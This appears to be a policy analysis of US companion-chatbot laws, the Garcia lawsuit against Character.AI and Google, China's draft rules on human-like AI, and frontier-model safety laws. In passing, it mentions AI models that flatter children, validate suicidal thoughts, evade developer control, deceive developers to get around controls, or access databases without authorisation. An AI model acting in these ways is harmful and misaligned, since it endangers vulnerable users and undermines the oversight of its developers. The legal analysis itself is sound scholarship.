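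Legislators weakened California's SB 243 as it moved through the legislature. The April version required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more. It also required regular third-party audits, which were still in the bill in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). According to a later analysis published by the California Legislature, self-reporting had replaced the audits and some supporters had withdrawn. The audits would only have checked whether an operator was complying with the law, and nobody would have had to examine the underlying model.

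The other states' laws are less clearly reactive. Washington's findings mention the risk of suicide among minors but no particular death, and Oregon's law has no findings. Both laws follow SB 243 and extend its approach to areas such as engagement techniques, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. New York's definitions and duties do not refer to an incident either, and its law took effect before California's.

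At least five states had passed companion-chatbot laws by spring 2026: California, New York, Washington, Oregon and Idaho. *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the spread of these laws. Other states were still considering bills at the time, so the total was probably higher by December.

### Who is an operator

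The California, New York, Washington and Oregon laws all put their duties on an "operator", which is the deployer in the five-layer scheme. Their definitions differ slightly:

- **California:** the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state".
- **New York:** the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers anyone who "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user", and mentions affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners.
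- **Washington:** the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers anyone who "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot.
- **Oregon:** the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers anyone who "controls or makes" a companion available to users.

Training a model does not make a company an operator under any of these definitions. New York's list of affiliates may stop a company from using a subsidiary to avoid the law, but it does not cover unaffiliated suppliers.

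Washington came closest to covering model developers too. As first filed, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) also counted anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator. A separate section exempted the underlying general-purpose models, unless they were offered as companions or behaved like them. Together, the two provisions might have covered a laboratory whose model acted like a companion inside another firm's app. Both were still in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) in January, but the enacted law contains neither. The drafts include no explanation for the removal, though the exemption for models was largely unnecessary once legislators had removed "develops".

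### What counts as a companion

California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do. It must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. In California, it must also be able to meet a user's social needs. Gluck thinks such definitions may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship.

The New York and Oregon laws define companion chatbots by their design. They cover only systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must have all three features, so a chatbot that only answers questions would fall outside both laws, even if its users became attached to it.

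All four laws exempt customer-service bots in some form. Washington's exemption does not cover bots that build a relationship with customers and provoke emotional responses.

### What operators have to do

| | California | New York | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | If a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours for minors |
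| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users to help | Detect suicidal thoughts; refer users to help | The same, plus measures against harmful content; covers eating disorders | The same, plus further steps if the user continues |
| Limits on engagement techniques | None | None | Eight listed techniques, for minors | Reward schedules and guilt, for minors |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None | Protocol and number of referrals, published online | Yearly public report |
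| Who can enforce it | Injured users | Attorney general | Injured users and attorney general | Injured users |

The crisis protocol is the duty most closely connected to Sewell's death. The New York State Legislature's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), for example, prohibits anyone from providing an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a service such as the 988 hotline. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot responds if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral.

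Washington and Oregon restrict emotional manipulation more than California does. In Washington, an operator must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from imitating a romantic partner to a minor, encouraging the minor to keep secrets from parents, or acting abandoned when the minor wants to leave. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, has no such rule, so the law most clearly connected to Sewell's death does not prohibit a chatbot from posing as a 14-year-old's girlfriend. It does require operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors or telling those users to engage in sexual conduct.

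The protections for minors also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. California requires actual knowledge that the user is a minor, so a teenager who enters a false birth date may get no extra protection there. Washington also covers chatbots directed to minors, and Oregon also covers users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors. Gluck considers Oregon's rule the broadest.

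In California and Oregon, an injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that Oregon's law does not define a violation, so claims could accumulate. An app that failed 40 times to remind a teenager to take a break might owe $1,000 or $40,000, depending on how a court counts violations. Washington sets no fixed sum, but a court can triple the actual damages, and according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, the increase is capped at $25,000.

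### A small app that rents a large model

A five-person company sells a companion app in all four states. It writes the characters' personalities, designs the app and collects the subscription fees, but the replies come from a language model it rents from a large AI lab.

The company is the operator and has all the duties. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* advises that it cannot delegate them to the firm that supplies the model. The company can do most of the work without changing the model. A timer can trigger the reminders, and a separate program can scan messages for suicidal thoughts and show the hotline number in place of the model's reply. The company can also give the model written instructions not to flirt with minors, but it will have to check whether the model follows them.

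Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from misrepresenting its training data to a minor. This duty is harder to carry out because the operator may not know what data the laboratory used to train the model. It is the only duty in the four laws that mentions training data, and it doesn't restrict what data the laboratory may use.

The California and New York laws impose no duties on the laboratory, because it does not offer the companion to users. Under the Washington and Oregon laws, a lawyer could argue that the laboratory "controls" the chatbot, since it can cut off the app's access to the model. That argument is probably weak, because the laboratory doesn't decide who may use the app, and Washington's legislators deleted the word that would have covered developers. No court has considered the point, because neither law is in force yet.

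The app company can try to shift some of the work to the laboratory by contract, an option that Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* discusses. The contract might require the laboratory to supply filters or records, but the laboratory would owe them to the app company, not to the state. An app company with five employees also has little power to change a large laboratory's standard terms.

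### The laboratory's own chatbot

When the same laboratory also runs a chatbot for the public, it is the operator of that chatbot and has the same duties as the small app if the chatbot counts as a companion.

A general chatbot may well count as a companion chatbot under California's definition. If it remembers its users, it can sustain something like a relationship with them, and the exemption for productivity tools covers only bots used solely for that purpose. But the Assembly committee's analysis contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with apps marketed as companions, and a laboratory could cite that contrast in its defence. The same analysis warned that general chatbots can also harm vulnerable people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects continuing uncertainty about such products.

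Washington's definition is about as broad. The New York and Oregon definitions probably leave out a general-purpose assistant unless the laboratory designed it to ask about people's feelings unprompted. New York also exempts systems that a company primarily designs and markets for research, technical assistance or efficiency.

Unlike the small app, the laboratory could also comply by retraining the model. But if it closed its chatbot and kept renting the same model to other companies, its duties under these laws would end, even though the model would be just as likely to encourage a troubled teenager.

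### The claims against Google

Garcia's lawsuit relied on general Florida law about defective products, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with computing services. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and it rehired both founders.

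On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling decided only whether those facts, if proved, could make Google liable.

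Florida law treats the supplier of a component as liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia's complaint described the app's model as "invented and initially built at Google" and claimed that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. Conway found these allegations enough to support the claim that Google had participated substantially. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its replies.

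The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and to show it Garcia relied on Google employees' research into the dangers of its models.

The judge rejected two defences that could have ended most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. FIRE argued in a brief that the output must be protected, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*.

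Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it strongly disagreed and had not created any component of the app. No jury heard the dispute. In January 2026 the parties reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the court filing quoted in Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the settlement included Google and both founders, and that the defendants also settled four other families' cases. The parties did not disclose the terms, so the public doesn't know whether Google paid anything.

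### Liability without a statute

The ruling shows that an injured family can bring a supplier of AI technology into court without any AI statute. It is less clear whether a family could do the same to an ordinary AI lab, because Google had unusually close ties to Character Technologies. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes their history as complex.

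The laboratory in the example clearly supplies a component, since the app's replies come from its model, but selling the same standard service to thousands of customers is probably not substantial participation in the app's design. Conway distinguished an earlier case in which a court found a company's participation insufficient even though it had helped a carmaker design seats. A family suing the laboratory would therefore probably have to prove that the model itself was defective. Conway's case ended before any court decided what makes a general-purpose model defective.

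Conway relied partly on the model and partly on Google's computing services, so it is also unsettled which component mattered. If computing services alone were enough, a cloud company that had never trained a model could be liable too. The ruling is a trial court's reading of Florida law, so it does not bind other courts.

The aiding-and-abetting claim could discourage developers from studying the risks of their models. Google's research into its models' risks became evidence that it knew about them, so a developer that had done no such research would be harder to sue on this theory. The component claim avoids much of this problem because strict product liability does not require knowledge of the defect.

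Families may have more reason to sue suppliers in future, because a bankrupt deployer may not be able to pay damages in full. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The new statutes do not prevent such lawsuits. SB 243, for example, adds its remedies to those under other laws and gives laboratories no immunity.

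### The five questions

The answer to all five questions is no for each of the four state laws. The laws bind a laboratory only as the operator of its own chatbot, and none of their duties apply during training.

Of the layers they don't regulate, these laws come closest to evaluation, because an operator must have a crisis protocol before it can offer a companion chatbot. But they don't require anyone to test the chatbot or its model before release, unlike some later chatbot rules, including parts of California's Adam's Law and China's rules. California's definition refers to what a system is "capable of", but only to identify which products are companions. It sets no threshold for how capable the model must be, so a chatbot that acts as a friend qualifies whether it runs on a weak model or a frontier model. The harm can be as grave as a child's death and still not be catastrophic as the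 frontier-model laws define it.

Under product liability law, a court might hold a developer responsible for a defective model. But a lawsuit like Garcia's would still require an injured person, so a developer that trained a dangerous model would not be liable if it had not yet harmed anyone.

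## Chatbot laws that require testing or govern training data

After 16-year-old Adam Raine died in April 2025, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him information about methods. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, at an event where Adam's mother spoke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*.

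The name and legislative record of Adam's Law both show that it is reactive. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July hearing, describes Adam's death and other cases of harm linked to chatbots. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks before they release it.

### The veto and the ballot measure

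In 2025 the California legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited anyone from making a companion chatbot available to minors if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with a child. The ban would have applied even if the chatbot rarely behaved this way. Almost any chatbot built on a language model can produce a harmful reply if a user pushes it long enough, so few companies could have been sure of complying.

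Newsom vetoed AB 1064 for roughly this reason, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to develop another bill in 2026, according to the veto message reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed pressure from technology companies. The two explanations can both be true, since the companies did oppose the bill and its wording gave the governor a real reason to worry.

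Early in 2026 Common Sense Media joined OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing, to propose a ballot measure on chatbots that included age checks, risk assessments, audits and limits on content. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to its sponsors drafting it outside the legislature, and the sponsors halted the effort. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

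OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in negotiating the bill, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI eventually supported the bill, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

### Who has duties under Adam's Law

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines an operator as "a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and organisations that offer one only to their own staff. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) notes that this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

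Every operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children (users under 18). For apps, the operator will mostly rely on an age signal sent by the phone's operating system. Where no signal can establish a user's age, as on many websites, the operator must use the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The proposed regulations under that law reject self-declared ages, so a teenager could no longer avoid the protections just by typing a false birth date.

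Most of the other duties apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. Forlini writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. This is mostly right, but if its chatbot counts as a companion, Anthropic would still have to check users' ages and publish how it does so.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties begin on July 1. It deletes SB 243's rules for users the operator knows are minors, including the reminders every three hours to take a break. Because it sets no later date for that deletion, California seems to have neither the old rules nor the new law's main duties in force for the first half of 2027.

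### Duties toward children and the meaning of covered harm

Adam's Law lists specific duties toward minors rather than imposing a general duty of care, which would let a court decide case by case whether an operator had been careful enough. For example, an operator that allows children must have a crisis protocol, and must by default turn off push notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

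The closest thing to a duty of care is a requirement to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour toward a child. The chatbot must not, for instance:

- encourage self-harm, disordered eating or violence against others;
- express or simulate romantic interest;
- claim to be conscious or human;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- use flattery out of proportion to the context.

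SB 243 did not cover most of these. An operator could now be held liable in California if its chatbot posed as a 14-year-old's girlfriend, as in the Florida case that led to SB 243, unless the operator had taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

The duty to assess risks depends on a separate term, "covered harm", which includes four kinds of harm that can result when a child uses such a chatbot:

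1. physical harm or loss of money, if it was reasonably foreseeable;
2. severe mental or emotional harm, if it was foreseeable and a reasonable child would suffer it;
3. a highly offensive breach of the child's legal right to privacy;
4. illegal discrimination.

A "child safety risk" is a reasonably foreseeable risk that a child will suffer one of these harms. The second kind of harm must be severe, and it must be one that a reasonable child would suffer. A chatbot that briefly upsets an unusually sensitive child would not meet this standard.

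### The risk assessment before release

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must complete a risk assessment before making a new or substantially modified version available in California. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A chatbot already on the market needs no assessment until its next such update, which will probably come within months for most products.

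The assessment must summarise "the results of any evaluation of each covered harm" and describe how the operator tests for those harms. It must cite the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted, describe any tests that don't rely on public benchmarks, and name the outside experts who helped develop new methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests.

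The word "any" weakens the requirement, because an operator could argue that it must summarise only the evaluations it conducted, even if it conducted none. A court would probably still expect some testing of each covered harm, since the rest of the section assumes that the operator has a method for evaluating those harms and requires it to justify a limited one. But the law sets no minimum number of tests and no score that a chatbot must reach.

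Before release, the operator must also take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the release, and it doesn't have to send the assessment to the state or publish it. The public gets only a child safety policy with a high-level description of the protections.

### The independent audit

An operator must also have an independent auditor check its compliance by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes the chatbot public, whichever is later, and every two years after that. It also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A large company will therefore need an audit before some of its releases from 2029 on.

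The auditor examines the operator's policies, internal controls, and records of how it tested its safeguards. The law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot independently, so an auditor who relied on the operator's test records could still comply.

Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit until 2032. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate law on auditors, AB 1405, determines which one applies. Ramos reported that Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before he signed Adam's Law, so the shorter version should apply. That version leaves the auditors' qualifications and independence to other laws.

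### The attorney general and families

The attorney general receives a summary of each audit within 30 business days and can obtain the full report "for cause". The report stays confidential, though the operator must post a high-level summary online. By 2028 the attorney general must set up a system for the public to report problems with companion chatbots.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 2,000 children could cost a company $10 million.

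Under Adam's Law, families can sue if a child suffers actual harm, but only over five of the duties, including the crisis protocol, the default settings and the list of forbidden behaviour. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Families cannot sue under the law over an operator's skipped risk assessment or audit, so only public prosecutors enforce the duty to test. Adam's Law leaves other laws intact, so a family suing under one of them could still use a missing assessment as evidence of carelessness.

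### A firm that only supplies the model

A laboratory that trains a model and rents it to other companies has no duty under Adam's Law, because it does not make a companion chatbot available to users. The five-person company in the SB 243 example, which runs its companion app on a rented model, would have to do the risk assessment itself. It can do much of this without access to the model's internals, by posing as a 13-year-old user in a few hundred conversations and counting the harmful replies.

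Fixing the problems found in testing may be harder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, arises when developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful. It cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often than people did. The laboratory controls the training that uses this feedback. The app company can instruct the model not to flatter children, or filter its replies, but the tendency remains in the model.

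Model updates also make compliance difficult. If the laboratory replaces the model behind the app, the app may suddenly behave differently. That would probably count as a substantial modification, and the app company would need a new assessment before its users received the change. It can comply only if the laboratory warns it in advance or keeps the old model running, so app companies now have a reason to ask for these terms in their contracts.

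In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, urging them to test their models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering them to the public, and to report publicly on their datasets. Adam's Law adopts the idea of testing before release but applies it to the chatbot and its operator rather than to the model.

The law does affect training data in one respect. Operators may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only as needed for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested. Training the next model on a child's conversations probably goes beyond those purposes, at least if the conversations identify the child, although a company could argue that training "maintains" its service. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for an explicit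 ban on training with children's conversations, but the final text doesn't include one.

### What industry objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of business groups, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. The coalition mainly objected that the bill's duties were too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

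The bill's authors replied that these products had already been linked to suicides and that families should not have to bear the risk. In *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said that they had negotiated for months but "held the line on the essential safeguards". A comparison of the June version with the final text only partly supports her claim.

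| Provision | June 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit | Every year | Every two years, and before some modifications; smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of covered harm | As soon as practicable if suicide or self-harm is imminent, unless the operator gives direct access to a crisis line instead |
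| Lawsuits by families | Over violations generally, with punitive damages | Over five duties, without punitive damages |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes | No |

The changes address several of the industry's objections. Removing SB 243's rules for minors ended much of the overlap, and the revenue exemption frees startups from the audits for several years, though not from the risk assessments. The main drawback was weaker outside oversight. But tying the assessment to a release improved the bill, because a yearly assessment could have come 11 months after children started using a new chatbot.

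Another objection is constitutional, because much of the law concerns what a chatbot may say. The committee's staff answered that the bill mostly covered statements that would probably make an adult legally liable if they said them to a child. This answer is persuasive for encouraging suicide, but much less so for flattery or claiming a special understanding of a child, which adults often do legally. The duty to assess risks is easier to defend because it leaves the operator free to choose what its chatbot says.

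### China's measures on human-like AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took a broader approach in its draft measures on human-like ("anthropomorphic") AI interaction services, published on December 27, 2025. The draft covers services that imitate human personality and communication to interact emotionally with the public. The regulator and other agencies appear to have jointly issued the final version in April 2026, effective July 15. The provisions described here are from the draft, and the final wording may differ.

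The draft goes further into training than any of the US chatbot laws. When a provider pre-trains or fine-tunes a model, it must:

- use datasets that conform to "core socialist values" and reflect traditional Chinese culture;
- clean and label the data, and guard against poisoning, which means planting harmful material in the data;
- make the data more diverse;
- assess the safety of synthetic data, which other AI systems have generated;
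- make sure that the data come from lawful and traceable sources.

Providers also need a user's separate consent before they train a model on that user's conversations.

These duties apply to the company that provides the service. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own model and runs a companion app on it must follow them during training. A laboratory that only licenses a model to an app company is not a provider under the draft, though other Chinese rules on generative AI may apply to it. The app company has little training data to manage unless it fine-tunes the model. The draft therefore regulates training, but it covers model developers only when they also provide the service.

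A provider must conduct a security assessment and report it to the provincial internet authority when it launches a human-like service of any size or adds such features to an existing one. The provider must do this again if new technology changes the service significantly, or if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These user thresholds depend on a product's popularity, so a powerful model with few users would not reach them.

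The assessment covers matters such as users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider recognises and responds to users in danger. If a user threatens suicide, for example, a human has to take over the conversation. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment, which gives distributors a role they do not have under Adam's Law.

The Chinese draft does not meet the test for a reactive law because it cites no death or other incident and its stated aims are general. Several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had received worldwide attention by then, and the drafters may well have had them in mind, but a similar subject does not establish a link to any particular case.

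### Testing for child safety and testing for catastrophic ability

Adam's Law and the Chinese draft both require evaluation, in some cases before release, which brings them closer to the rules against catastrophic risk than the earlier chatbot laws are. But testers find only what they look for, and neither measure requires testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

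An assessor under Adam's Law would probably test the finished chatbot, in the form children will use, to see how it tends to behave, such as how often it encourages a distressed teenager to keep a secret. A tester looking for catastrophic abilities instead tries to find the most the underlying model can do, because a determined attacker will look for ways around its usual behaviour.

| | Child-safety assessment | Test for weapons or hacking ability |
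|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | The chatbot, with its filters and default settings | The model, often with its safeguards removed |
| Typical task | A long conversation in which a "child" hints at self-harm | Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in software |
| Bad result | The chatbot encourages the child or offers no help | The model succeeds |
| Usual remedy | Filters, instructions or retraining | Restricted access, stronger security or a delayed release |

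A chatbot can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a company builds a study companion on a frontier model, and in 5,000 simulated conversations it never flirts, never flatters excessively and refers every simulated child who is suicidal to a crisis line. The company can release it under Adam's Law, even if the same model could break into a hospital's network for anyone who got past the filters. A much weaker model that poses no danger to any network would need fixing before release if it kept telling lonely 13-year-olds that nobody else understands them.

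This gap remains even though covered harm includes physical harm, because the harm has to result from a child's use of the chatbot and the operator needs to mitigate only risks to children. The assessment therefore doesn't cover an adult who wants help with a weapon. The committee's list of chatbot-linked harms includes a mass shooting at Florida State University. The 20-year-old suspect exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack, and Adam's Law's protections for children would not have applied to him.

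A company can reuse an assessment it made under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. A test for catastrophic abilities is very unlikely to qualify, so a laboratory that runs a chatbot for teenagers will need both kinds of evaluation. It may be able to use the same staff and the same practice of documenting tests before a release, but it cannot reuse the results.

### The five questions

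| Question | Adam's Law | AB 1064 (vetoed) | China's draft measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the model developer in that role? | No, only operators | No, only those who make a chatbot available to minors | No, only providers of human-like services |
| Does it apply during training? | No, but it limits the use of children's personal information | No | Yes, if the provider trains or fine-tunes the model itself |
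| Does it require evaluation before release? | Yes, for harm to children | Not expressly, but a company would have had to test to know whether it complied | Yes, a security assessment at launch |
| Does it use a compute or capability threshold? | No | Not for dangerous abilities in general, but it would have banned chatbots foreseeably capable of harming children | No, it uses numbers of users |
| Does it address catastrophic harm? | No | No | No, although a possible effect on national security can trigger an assessment |

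## Frontier-model laws and whether any was a reaction to an incident

A laboratory that trains a very large model and only licenses the weights has hardly any duties under the deepfake and chatbot laws. Four other laws apply to it: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share one core template, and the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

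### Who has duties, and for which risks

The state laws apply to a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. (A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks.) Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Firms that only use, host or build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). These laws therefore reverse the approach of the chatbot laws by placing duties on the laboratory that supplies the model instead of the small company that runs a companion app on it.

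All three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

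1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

A shooting that killed ten people would not meet this definition, whatever a chatbot had told the gunman. Neither would 60 suicides in one year that followed separate conversations with the same chatbot, because they would not be a single incident.

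The EU's AI Act defines danger more loosely, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the supply chain and significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

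| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Safety framework | Yes, public | Yes, public | Yes, public | Not in the Act, but in a voluntary code |
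| Evaluation | As the developer's framework provides | Same | Same | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
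| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit | August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

In the three states, a developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What a frontier developer has to do

The main document the state laws require is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer publishes its methods for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including security for unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also explain how it sets and tests its own capability thresholds, and it must follow the framework it publishes.

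The laws let developers decide how strict their frameworks are. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the week of the final votes, says that the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage these risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a 200-question test on biological weapons and to treat a score of 80% as dangerous. It can release a model that scores 79%. The state could penalise the developer for skipping the test, but not for choosing an easy one. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) files the Illinois law under "testing requirement", which is accurate only in the sense that developers must run the tests they promise.

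A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Unlike any of the chatbot laws, this second requirement can apply to a model that has never been available to customers.

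The incident reports are narrower than they sound. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- theft or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

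*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under these laws, a developer generally doesn't have to report such a break-in if it hurts nobody, does less than $1 billion in damage and involves no deception of the developer.

Penalties in the states are low for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, as Counsel Stack's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) shows. Legislators cut it from $10 million. A company whose chatbot negligently violated Adam's Law, affecting 2,000 children, could owe ten times California's current maximum. The penalty clauses in all three states mention only large frontier developers. A heavily funded laboratory with no product, and so no revenue, must still report incidents,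 but it is unclear what would happen if it didn't.

New York and Illinois add a form of registration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, it is one of the few duties anywhere that can apply while a model is still in training. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, the state does not evaluate the model, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois's nearly identical rule takes effect on January 1, 2027.

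### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

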